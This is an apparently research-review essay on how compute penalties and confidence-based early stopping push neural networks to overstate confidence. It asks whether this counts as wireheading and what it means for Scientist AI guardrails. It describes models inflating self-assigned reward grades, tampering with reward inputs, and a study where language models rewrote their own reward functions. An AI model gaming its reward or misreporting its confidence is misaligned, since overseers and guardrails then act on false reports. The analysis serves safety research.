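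Giving the forced inputs 20 times the weight, to make up for their small number, raises the loss from a false report to 0.04 and makes an accurate report better when the true chance is 0.70. But if the second step is worth the same 0.05 for an answer with a true chance of 0.85, the false report is still better, because it is only 0.05 from the truth. The incentive disappears entirely only if the signal learns only from the forced inputs, which means blocking the charge's gradient on all the others.

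Random continuation adds little computation. If 70% of images stop at layer 5 and the rest run all twelve layers, the average is 7.1 layers. Forcing a random 5% of images to run all twelve adds about 0.25 layers to that average, or 3.5%. The larger drawback is slow learning, because only about 13 images in a batch of 256 train the signal. Image classifiers can avoid the problem by running every exit on every training image, as most already do. Random continuation is more useful where a full run takes a lot of computation, as in reinforcement learning with long chains of thought, or where a system keeps learning while in use.

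The benefit could be lost unless the random draw comes after the network has produced its report and nothing in the input reveals the draw. If a forced chain of thought contained a phrase that ordinary chains lack, a model could learn to be accurate only when that phrase appeared. The signal is also trained on all inputs at each exit, while in use only some inputs reach the later exits, so the selection problem described earlier remains and the threshold needs its own calibration. For networks with a compute charge, random continuation as a training method is a proposal based on Chen and Kash's theorem, not on experiments.

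### Thresholds set from outside

Operators who can't retrain the network can still use statistical risk control to choose the threshold from held-out data, with a guarantee on the risk. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to early exits. The risk is the average increase in loss from exiting early instead of running the full network, and the user sets its highest acceptable value, ε.

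Simply picking the lowest threshold that met the target on the held-out data would be too optimistic, because the data might be easier than usual by chance. The researchers correct for this. With *n* held-out inputs and a loss of at most 1 per input, they pick the lowest threshold for which

> (*n* × measured risk + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100 held-out images and a target of 5%, the measured risk can be at most 4%. The true risk then stays below 5% on average over held-out samples. A stricter version keeps it below 5% in at least 90% of such samples. On four image networks, with 100 held-out images each, the first version ran about 61% fewer layers than the full networks, and the second ran about 46% fewer.

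The method also works without labels, by treating the full network's answer as correct and measuring how often the early answer differs. This requires running every held-out input through the whole network, so it is a form of forced continuation.

*Conformal Thinking* extends this to reasoning models. It tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems over 40 random splits, with only 50 problems for choosing the threshold. The correction kept the risk below the target, which many splits exceeded without it. The guarantee is only partial when the system also gives up on questions that seem unsolvable, because giving up changes which questions count towards the error rate.

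A low "risk" can mean less than an operator expects. *Conformal Thinking* counts wrong early answers as a share of all questions. If 10 questions in 100 stop early and 5 of those are wrong, the risk is 5%, although half of the early answers are wrong. Jazbec and colleagues measure only the gap to the full network, so a system can easily pass their test even if its full network is often wrong. They also note that their guarantee is an average over all inputs, which can hide a high error rate on one kind of input. They warn that misreading the guarantee can create a false sense of security.

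Risk control does not need an accurate confidence signal, because it sets the stopping threshold from errors on held-out data. If a distorted signal reports 0.90 for answers that are right 72% of the time, those errors will push the threshold above 0.90. The stopping decisions are then acceptable, but the reported confidence is still wrong. And if training has made the signal report 0.90 for answers whose true chances of being right range from 0.68 to 0.90, no threshold can separate the better answers from the worse ones, so the system has to stop on all of them or none.

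*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows a mild form of this effect. It applied risk control to models trained in three ways, and all three stayed within their targets. One model's confidence took only a few distinct values, so its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed, and an operator could not set the risk precisely. The model with finer-grained confidence used fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

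### When the inputs or the network change

The guarantee assumes that the inputs in use resemble the held-out ones. *Conformal Thinking* tested two violations of this assumption. When the held-out problems needed short chains and the test problems long ones, the rule for giving up exceeded its risk target, while the rule for stopping on high confidence was fairly robust. When the system moved between mathematics and science questions, the corrected thresholds still kept the risk below the target. The second result shows that the correction leaves some safety margin, but the guarantee does not cover such a change.

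Dong and colleagues moved stopping rules between tasks for four models and found that choosing the threshold again on the new task restored control of the risk. This requires enough data. With only 25 or 50 questions, no early exit passed the test, so the system went back to full reasoning, which is safe but saves no computation.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) keeps a separate threshold for each known kind of input. It uses the most cautious threshold for inputs it does not recognize and for everything that arrives after an alarm for changing data. A statistical alternative is to give more weight to the held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that if a few examples get very large weights, the bound on the risk becomes uninformative unless the held-out set is much larger. Capping the weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate.

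Retraining the network breaks the guarantee in a different way. The old held-out results apply to the old weights, and if the new threshold is part of the objective, training will push reports towards it. In the two-step case, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 and retraining would only raise the true chance at which false reports begin, from 0.68 to 0.73. Repeating this can lead to good stopping decisions, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's example, but the reports remain false. The operator also needs fresh held-out data after each retraining.

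### Charging by measured difficulty

The compute charge itself can depend on something the network doesn't report. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, scale the length penalty of a reasoning model by how often it solves each problem. During reinforcement learning the model attempts every problem several times, and the training code checks the answers and computes the solve rate. Each attempt then earns

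> 1 if the answer is right − β × length × solve rate,

where the solve rate counts as at least one success even if every attempt failed. Easy problems carry a high price per token and hard ones a low price.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

| Test set | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
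| MATH-500 | 2,326 | 646 | 81% | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,309 | 2,107 | 47% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3,906 | 2,254 | 22% | 24% |

The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so it must have hit the limit on many of its answers. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing within the limit. The trained model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before training.

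A model can't lower this penalty by sounding confident, because the solve rate comes from checked answers. Failing on purpose doesn't help either. With β at 0.0000001, as in the main experiment, the length penalty on a 4,000-token chain is at most 0.0004, while a right answer is worth 1.

Even such a small length penalty probably has an effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, in its standard form divides the differences in reward between attempts at the same problem by their spread. When every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division turns tiny differences into large ones. The same would happen when every attempt is wrong, so training would push the model towards short answers as strongly on problems it never solves as on the easiest ones, which is the opposite of what the design intends.

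The method also needs answers that a program can check, and Xiang, Blagden and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. It roughly halved the length of responses, but it cut phrases that signal checking by two thirds, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response, and phrases that signal a change of mind from 34.9 to 13.3. Accuracy held up in these tests, but a model would also rely on checking to notice errors in unfamiliar kinds of problems.

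The researchers didn't use a confidence signal to stop the model, so their results show less about distortion. The two-step case suggests that scaling the charge shrinks the incentive without removing it. Suppose the charge is 0.10 times the true chance of being right, and the second step is worth 0.05. An answer with a 0.70 chance of being right then has a charge of 0.07. Falsely reporting 0.90 loses 0.04 in accuracy and saves only 0.02, so the honest report scores better, whereas the flat charge of 0.10 favored the false one. For an answer with a 0.85 chance, the false report loses 0.0025 and saves 0.035, so it still scores better. The remaining distortion is limited to answers that are nearly good enough to stop on.

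### How selection brings the pressure back

Even if the training objective doesn't reward a false signal, choosing between versions of a network can. Suppose a team trains 20 equally accurate versions whose overconfidence differs by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the team keeps the version that saves the most computation at a threshold of 0.90, it will tend to pick an overconfident one, since higher reported confidence stops the network sooner. The most overconfident of 20 such versions is typically about 7 points above the average. This selection makes the released network overconfident even though training never pushed its confidence up.

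The same applies to settings such as the penalty per computation step, the number of training steps and the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that developers release. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues reported an earlier checkpoint of one model because its reward for right answers fell late in training. Choosing settings by accuracy doesn't distort the signal, but choosing them by tokens saved does, unless the team also measures the errors caused by stopping early.

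*Conformal Thinking* chooses between stopping signals in a better order, which would also work for checkpoints. It first discards every candidate whose corrected risk exceeds the target, then picks the one that uses the least compute from the rest. Overconfidence that causes too many errors therefore rules a candidate out. Repeated choices on the same held-out data will still favor candidates that did well on it by chance. *SHIFT-JEV* guards against this by proposing thresholds on one half of the data and testing them on the other, from strict to permissive, stopping at the first failure. A team that compares many checkpoints needs a final set of data that it hasn't used for any of the choices.

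The table matches the remedies to the three arrangements.

| Remedy | A: threshold added after training | B: compute charge in training | C: confidence is the reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block gradients or mask tokens | Protects accuracy if the signal trains alongside the task | Removes the direct push, but shared weights leave an indirect one | No help while confidence is the only reward | The charge no longer teaches earlier stopping |
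| Score confidence and reward right answers | Improves calibration | Not enough if the report also triggers the stop | Replaces the faulty reward | Needs checked answers and can lower accuracy |
| Continue at random | Supplies unbiased data for calibration | Removes the incentive if the signal learns only from these inputs | Helps only with an outside score | Extra computation and slower learning |
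| Risk-controlled threshold | The natural choice | Repairs the stopping but not the number, and needs repeating after each retraining | May find no usable threshold | Fresh data that resemble the inputs in use |
| Charge scaled by solve rate | Does not apply | Shrinks the incentive | Does not apply | Needs several checked attempts per problem |

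## Whether this counts as wireheading

Africa and Ting call the inflation of self-assigned grades wireheading. The term goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, recount that rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center soon became addicted to pressing a button that stimulated it, and even forgot to eat and sleep. Whether the term also fits an early-exit network that overstates its confidence to save computation depends on the definition, especially on whether the false signal has to be the reward itself.

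### Definitions built around the reward

Ring and Orseau formalized the idea as the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between the world and an agent's senses, and at every step the agent picks both an action and a program that rewrites its next observation. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It does this, if not sooner, once it thinks the probability that a box exists is above 1/(2 − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the average reward it can earn without the box. This threshold is 67% when *r̄* = 0.5 and 56% when *r̄* = 0.2, so an agent that can earn less without the box needs less evidence that one exists.

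A goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake observations that satisfy its goal, and an agent that values correct predictions uses it to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from observations it made up.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward an agent deserves from the reward it sees. In their example, a judge gives a chess-playing agent 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. They call this the inner reward, *ř*. The agent sees only the observed reward,

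> *r* = *d*(*ř*),

where *d* is the self-delusion function. With a working sensor, *d* changes nothing. If the agent alters its sensor to show 1 in every position, *d* returns 1 whatever the judge decided, and the agent no longer needs to win.

Everitt and colleagues later distinguished gaming a reward function from tampering with the reward process, which consists of the function and the information it receives. An agent games a flawed function if it earns rewards the designers did not intend while leaving the process alone. It tampers if it changes the function or breaks the link between the world and the function's input. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the input if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. The distinction is not sharp, because Everitt and colleagues also count input tampering as a kind of gaming.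 It also depends on what the designers assumed, such as that the agent would not change the reward function's code.

Current usage is often narrower. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reserves "reward tampering" for changing the scoring mechanism, for instance by replacing a checking function with one that always returns a pass. It uses "evaluation gaming" for passing a check without a real solution, such as by writing the expected answers into a program. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for tampering with the reward signal fed to the learning algorithm.

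### A definition built around measurement

In Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading*, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure progress towards that goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. The definition does not mention reward. Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and has the task of raising air pressure. It wireheads if it seizes the world's barometers and sets them to high readings, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would not be wireheading, because the pressure really would rise, although in a way that nobody wanted.

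To count as wireheading, the channel has to be narrow compared with the goal. One dome around the whole planet would not qualify, and there must be ambiguous cases as small domes grow and merge. Teaching to the test usually isn't wireheading either, because a school that does this pursues test results instead of education but still drills students in real skills.

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, adds that the label depends on what people want. Suppose a tester presses a button when an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI is rewarded only for button presses. If the AI tricks the tester into pressing it, that is wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want to be rid of, they want the button pressed, and the same trick is what they were hoping for.

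### Applying the definitions

Arrangement C, where confidence is the reward, fits the definitions of wireheading best. In the self-grading experiment, the model wrote both a summary and the number that training used as its reward. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the inner reward is the summary's quality, and *d* returns a grade near 1 whatever that quality is. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the grade is the reward function's input, and it no longer depends on the summary's quality. Armstrong's definition also fits, since one number is a very narrow channel compared with the work of writing a good summary.

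Under *RH-Detect*'s stricter usage, the case is less clear, because the model overwrote nothing. The designers asked it for a grade and used whatever it wrote as the reward. That is a reasonable objection to the word "tampering", but it makes little practical difference, because the designers built the experiment to see whether the grade would stop tracking quality, and it did.

Rewards based on a model's own probabilities are harder to classify. Training can raise the probability of an answer without changing the answer. This is closer to wireheading, because only the reward signal changes. Training can also make the model repeat a phrase, so that it really is more certain about its next word. This is closer to gaming, because the reward measures that certainty correctly, but certainty was meant to be a proxy for correctness.

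In arrangement B, with a compute charge, the reward stays accurate. In the two-step case, a network reports 0.90 for an answer with a 0.70 chance of being right. The Brier score correctly penalizes the false report, and the compute charge correctly counts the smaller number of steps the network ran. The total loss is still lower than for honest reporting, so the network does better by the objective its designers specified. The false report misleads only the stopping rule, which ends the computation when it receives 0.90. Under definitions of wireheading based on reward, this is gaming instead. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes wireheading as decoupling the reward from what it was meant to refer to, and here only the confidence signal has been decoupled.

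Armstrong's definition can give the opposite result. If the goal is to stop only on answers that are 90% likely to be right, the confidence signal is the narrow channel that measures progress towards it, and training has changed the signal instead of achieving the goal. If the developers care only about the total of errors and computation, the network did what they wanted, as in the case of the inspector. Anyone who reads the reported 0.90 as a probability has the first goal, so for them this counts as wireheading.

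A halting unit under a compute charge usually has nothing to tamper with, because the halting scores in standard ACT aren't supposed to match any quantity in the world. But when ACT charges for the expected number of steps, the scores measure the amount of computation. The networks that ran six steps but were charged for about one had changed this measurement without reducing the computation. This is input tampering, and the clearest case of wireheading in arrangement B.

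In arrangement A, where engineers add the threshold after training, the signal may be just as wrong, but the network got no reward for making it wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that inaccurate models of the world cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die even though nothing has corrupted their reward.

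The model that learned to refuse questions so that it could correctly predict its own failure resembles the AI that filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The model's confidence was accurate and its score was correct, but it had changed the thing being measured in a way that nobody wanted.

| Case | Self-delusion | Reward tampering | Manipulating a narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threshold added after training | No | No | No |
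| B: the reported confidence also triggers the stop | No | No, gaming | Yes, if the goal is to stop only on reliable answers |
| B: halting scores, charge on the steps run | No | No | No |
| B: halting scores, charge on the expected steps | Yes | Yes, of the input | Yes |
| C: the model's own grade is the reward | Yes | Yes, of the input | Yes |
| Accurate confidence is the reward, and the model refuses questions | No | No, gaming | No |

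### What the metalevel adds

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) treat the metalevel, where a system decides which computations to run rather than what to answer, as a separate decision problem. The state is the system's current belief. The actions are computations, each of which updates the belief and subtracts λ from the reward, plus an action that stops computing and acts on the belief. The reward for stopping is the payoff the system expects given its current belief. Callaway and colleagues note that this equals the true payoff on average only if the system's model is unbiased.

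The system therefore acts on its belief and also uses it to measure whether more computation is worthwhile. One of their test problems shows why this matters. The system predicts which of two things will happen, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each computation adds one piece of evidence for one of the two outcomes.

Suppose the belief's tally is 2 to 1. The favored side has a probability of 2/3, and stopping is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Two more pieces of evidence would raise that value to 0.40 on average, so they are worth collecting if each lowers the payoff by less than about 0.03. Suppose something then overwrites the tally with 20 to 1. The estimated value of stopping jumps to 0.90, although the true value is still 0.33. The estimated value of more evidence falls almost to zero, because the other side would need 19 more pieces than the favored one to draw level. The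 false tally therefore removes the reason to run the computation that would have corrected it.

A stopping signal stuck on high confidence differs from other false measurements because it ends the search for further evidence. If a barometer is stuck on "high", people can still check a second one.

Callaway and colleagues' system could not corrupt its own belief in this way, because fixed rules of probability updated the tally and training adjusted only four weights for estimating the value of further computation. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) separates these two functions further. Its state is the full transcript of every computation the system ran and what each one returned, so any estimate has to follow from that record. A neural network has no such separation, because the same weights produce the evidence, the belief and the number the stopping rule uses, and training can change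 all of them.

Stopping too soon does not by itself show that the confidence signal is corrupted. *Selecting Computations* (2012) studied a rule that looks only one computation ahead and found that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. At a tally of 2 to 1, for example, one more piece of evidence can at most produce a tie. The rule therefore assigns no value to continuing and stops, even though its belief is undistorted.

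Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, come closest to formally describing how an agent can corrupt its own beliefs. They start from a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt, and so has a reason to close its eyes. One remedy is to base the reward on what the robot believes about the room, since closing its eyes doesn't make it believe the dirt is gone. But the robot might then edit the belief in its memory, or rewrite the routine that forms its beliefs so that it always concludes the room is clean.

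Training an early-exit network is more like the second of these attacks, because it changes the weights that compute confidence for every photograph rather than editing the confidence value for one.

Majha and colleagues also ran simulations on square grids 7 to 20 cells wide, where an agent could step on a tile that corrupted its reward or its observations. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the tile, while agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used it. The simulations did not include corrupted beliefs, so that part of the account remains theoretical.

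### The objection that no agent is present

All these definitions describe an agent that does something to get a reward. A photograph classifier doesn't plan, and it receives no reward while it runs. Gradient descent, which trains it, doesn't plan ahead either. Majha and colleagues say they are mainly interested in cases where exploiting the design is the rational choice for the agent, and a classifier makes no such choice.

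There is also an argument that a real agent would refuse to corrupt its beliefs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves that an agent which judges every change to itself by its present values will not change those values, because a future self with different values would do worse by the present ones. The same reasoning applies to beliefs in the example above. With a tally of 2 to 1, the system can work out that changing it to 20 to 1 would leave the true value of stopping at 0.33, so it would gain nothing. On this argument, a network that is an agent should refuse to distort its confidence, and the term "wireheading" doesn't apply to a network that isn't an agent.

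Selection can produce the same behavior without foresight, which weakens the second half of this dilemma. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, as a means to reward, if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and neither of their conditions requires the agent to understand how the event leads to reward.

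The self-grading experiment used an equally simple training algorithm, which compared the reward for each response with a running average and made the response more likely if the reward was higher. Suppose a model writes grades of 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, whatever the quality of its summaries. The average is 0.8, so training makes 0.9 more likely and 0.7 less likely. The grades rise although nothing in the procedure represents cheating. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because a guaranteed reward is more attractive when honest work on an ambiguous task is likely to earn little. Ring and Orseau's threshold changes in the same direction.

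An older program, EURISKO, shows the same effect without gradients. Douglas Lenat built it around 1980 to search for useful rules of thumb, or heuristics. Lenat writes in *Nature of Heuristics III* that it gave each concept and rule a worth between 0 and 1,000 for how useful it had been and, other things being equal, preferred rules of higher worth. It also recorded who had created each one. LessWrong's page on the program describes a heuristic that entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, and so got used more often. The heuristic couldn't have planned this; it spread because the program rewarded the record of having been useful.

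Hibbard's proof doesn't rule out false reports by a trained network either. It assumes that the environment cannot rewrite the agent's program, but training rewrites a network's weights. It also covers only changes to the agent's values, while a false report may serve the values the agent already has. In the two-step case with a charge of 0.10, the false report has the lower expected loss, so an agent judging by its present beliefs would choose it. With a charge of 0.08, it would not.

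Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans with its current model of the world has no reason to influence its later models if the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An early-exit network's confidence is not private, because the stopping rule uses it. Everitt and colleagues give a comparable example for reward functions, in which an agent might change its own to convince others that it will cooperate.

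Commenters on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagreed about how well current values protect even a planning agent from wireheading. One argued that an agent that judges plans by its current model would reject every kind of tampering, since breaking its camera would leave just as much trash on the floor. Another replied that the agent's current values could still favor a future in which it has seized the source of its reward. Whether they do depends on what the agent has learned to value, which its design alone doesn't determine.

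The wireheading label can apply even without an agent, but a network without one should behave differently from a planning agent. With a hard threshold, a planning agent would raise its reported confidence straight from an honest 0.70 to 0.90, while ordinary gradient descent would never move the network towards 0.90. A planning agent might also exploit a new channel the first time it came across one, whereas a trained network distorts the signals that training rewarded it for distorting, along with any that depend on the same weights.

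### What depends on the label

A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, since both had the same remedy, a reward that matches the real goals. Another replied that the remedies might differ. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is measured. They argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the goal, while wireheading calls for a system that cannot control its own reward signal.

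This matters in arrangement C because a more careful self-grading prompt or a more detailed scale would still let the model set its own reward, and training would inflate the new grades as it did the old ones. The reward has to come from a source other than the model's self-grade.

In arrangement B, the label matters less, because remedies for tampering work even though the case looks more like gaming. Everitt and colleagues found that most of their solutions keep sensitive quantities off the path from the agent's actions to its reward. Some evaluate the future with the current version of a quantity, and others rely on something the agent cannot influence. Blocking the gradient through the stopping decision serves the same purpose. Where training uses reinforcement learning and there is no gradient to block, a frozen copy of the network could decide when to stop, so a new report would not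 affect the computation that follows it. This proposal is by analogy, and the frozen copy would need to be replaced regularly as the network improved.

Hibbard's paper is a useful guide to what such a block should separate. An agent cannot use its existing model of the world to judge a better one in advance, so it has to learn the better model from what has already happened. A proper score trains confidence this way, by comparing past reports with outcomes. A compute charge adjusts the same number according to what it will cause next. Keeping the two apart is sensible whether or not the failure is called wireheading.

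Everitt and colleagues warn that their methods don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward. Arrangement B therefore needs both a stopping decision protected from the network's reports and a score that rewards accurate confidence and right answers.

The label can also affect how people judge the danger, because "wireheading" suggests a system that would rewrite its own reward if it had the chance. A distorted stopping signal is poor evidence of that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models did rewrite their own reward functions. The models were trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then tampered with their rewards in tasks they had not trained on. This happened less than 1% of the time, after a training sequence that may not arise naturally. However,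 neither retraining the models on behavior that did not game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. Inflating a number that the network already produces requires much less ability than finding and rewriting the code behind a reward.

The opposite mistake is to call the failure ordinary overconfidence, which suggests that rescaling the signal once will repair it for good.

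Calling this distortion wireheading does not change whether the network's confidence reports are false, how much damage early stopping does, or how an auditor tests whether training caused the error.

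## What it means for predictors designed to have no goals

Some researchers want to build AI systems that never acquire goals, by rewarding only accurate predictions in training. A penalty on computation would also reward the systems for computing less. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed one such design, Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, wrote requirements for its central part and argued that training that met them would be unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Neither paper describes a trained system or discusses a penalty on computation, so any conclusion about such a penalty is an inference from the requirements.

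### A predictor behind a guardrail

The Predictor, the central part, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which follows from a fixed dataset and a starting preference for simple theories. Human writing enters the dataset as a record that someone made a claim, so training does not reward the Predictor for repeating the claim or adopting the writer's aims. The effects of its answers on the world never feed back into the same training run.

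The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, decides what to release and can use the Predictor as a guardrail. To do this, the scaffold gets two estimates of the probability of a specified harm, one if an action goes ahead and one if it does not. It converts both to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the action if going ahead would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

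Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch that might interrupt an essential service. Suppose the chance of an outage is 0.001 without the patch and 0.004 with it. The patch raises the log-odds from −6.91 to −5.52, an increase of 1.39, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks it.

### Who decides how much the Predictor computes

The Predictor can estimate a probability directly, in one pass through the network. Alternatively, a second network, the Explainer, can propose statements relevant to the question, such as "the patch restarts the login server". The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the outage is given that statement, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues expect averaging to improve on the direct estimate, which may be incoherent. But they do not specify when the system should average, how many samples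 it should draw, or which component decides this.

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues comes closer to a rule. It adds variable-length reasoning when the system is in use, and suggests training it to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the predicted probability. Favoring short explanations works like a penalty on compute, and favoring less uncertainty works like a reward for confidence, so the suggestion combines arrangements B and C. However, it applies to the explanations and not directly to the Predictor's answers.

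Whether this causes distortion depends on how coherent the Predictor is. Suppose it gives a 0.2 chance that the patch restarts the login server, a 0.016 chance of an outage if it does, and a 0.001 chance of an outage if it does not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.016 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.004, which matches the direct estimate. If the Predictor is perfectly coherent, every explanation gives the same average, so the Explainer can't gain by choosing one over another.

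If the Predictor wrongly gives 0.006 instead of 0.016, the average falls to 0.002, which is closer to certainty. An Explainer rewarded for reducing uncertainty would learn to propose this statement because the Predictor is wrong about it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models have this kind of coherence even though they weren't trained for it.

"Uncertainty" could also mean how much repeated estimates of the probability differ. The reward would then favor explanations on which the estimates agree, whether or not they are right. Bengio and colleagues plan to counter this by requiring the statements in an explanation to be jointly probable. The 2026 paper proposes a stronger safeguard for any learned component that chooses which outside tools to call, defining its success as improving the Predictor's training objective. Applying that rule to the Explainer would reward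 explanations only for accuracy.

The scaffold can also make the amount of checking depend on the Predictor's estimate. In Lu and Bengio's account, explicit criteria determine whether an action proceeds, must wait, or needs more verification or human approval. This is arrangement A if engineers add the criteria after training.

### A low estimate ends the check

Suppose the scaffold starts with the direct estimate and skips the averaging if the estimated increase in log-odds is below 0.75, a level it treats as clearly safe. Suppose also that averaging would give the correct figure of 0.004 for the patch.

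| Direct estimate of an outage | Increase in log-odds | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.69 | Skips the averaging and allows the patch |
| 0.004 | 1.39 | Averages, confirms 0.004 and blocks the patch |
| 0.008 | 2.09 | Averages, corrects the estimate to 0.004 and blocks the patch |

The system corrects an estimate that is too high, but an estimate that is too low makes it skip the step that would have corrected the error. This happens even without a compute charge, though there is then no particular reason for the Predictor's errors to be on the low side.

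### How a charge moves the training target

Requirement 3.34 in the 2026 paper is that the training objective equals zero at the posterior and is positive everywhere else. Suppose training also adds a penalty λ whenever the system averages. If the Predictor gives the accurate direct estimate of 0.004, the system averages and the total loss is λ. If it gives 0.002, the system skips the averaging and the loss is only the squared error, (0.004 − 0.002)² = 0.000004. The inaccurate estimate therefore has the lower loss whenever λ is greater than 0.000004.

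Scoring by cross-entropy raises the loss from the false estimate nearly 200-fold, but only to about 0.0008. Rare harms are especially exposed to this problem because an error of only 0.002 barely affects the score but halves the estimated risk, which matters a great deal for the guardrail.

The charge also undermines the main reason Bengio and colleagues give for expecting Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power. They argue that its objective has a single best solution and that more training brings the Predictor closer to it. With the charge, that solution includes the false estimate, so more training would make the Predictor more reliably wrong about the patch.

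Scoring only the final estimate can also leave several equally good solutions, as in the two-step case. For example, direct estimates of 0.004 and 0.4 both lead to averaging. Bengio and colleagues want every query to have a unique answer because a choice among equally good answers could let a hidden process influence the world.

A fixed amount of averaging on every query avoids both problems. It adds the same amount of computation for every Predictor, so the best one is still the posterior. It also preserves a safeguard in the 2025 proposal, under which a network with limited computation would lose accuracy if it used some of that computation on a hidden plan.

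### Whether saving compute is a forbidden reward

Requirement 3.36 forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor because of the downstream consequences of deploying its answers. The system does the computation before it releases an answer, so the requirement, read literally, allows a penalty on computation.

The formal version of the rule probably also allows a penalty that depends only on the size of an estimate. Bengio and colleagues consider ways of relabeling future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. The objective must give a Predictor the same score after the relabeling, so it can't favor one of two futures that are equivalent under the prior. A penalty based only on the size of an estimate meets this requirement because its total stays the same, as long as training includes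 queries about both futures equally often, which another requirement ensures.

Some ways of saving compute would break the rule against rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. For example, if a high estimate of harm sends an action to a human reviewer, and training penalizes the Predictor for the reviewer's time, the penalty depends on a consequence of its answer. Choosing the version of the Predictor that uses the least compute after release would also break the rule, because Bengio and colleagues allow selection only on measures computed from the fixed dataset. An ordinary compute penalty would pass an audit that checked only for rewards from consequences, so the audit also has to check that the posterior still minimizes the objective.

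### Whether the errors would line up

One underestimate of a small risk rarely causes a catastrophe. The 2026 safety argument concerns harms that need many underestimates, or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They group Predictors by training loss and prove that

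> chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. The argument depends on both numbers being small.

To show why *R* should be small, they imagine a guardrail on a chatbot that gives mental-health support and gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of Predictors wrongly passed any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that passed all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure is illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

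A compute charge would give the errors a common cause. If the errors were independent, even a 90% chance of passing each reply would give only about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ chance of passing all 10,000. But if training lowers every estimate within a certain range, and all the critical replies fall in that range, they all pass. The relevant probability is then the chance that training produces this bias, which could be high because the charge rewards it.

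A false estimate is favored only while the loss from inaccuracy is smaller than the saving, which limits the range of distortion. The guardrail would still block a plainly dangerous reply, but the bias would let through replies slightly over the limit, and the chatbot example consists of gradual influence over many replies. Bengio and colleagues also warn that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable total, so the guardrail's limit on each release isn't enough by itself.

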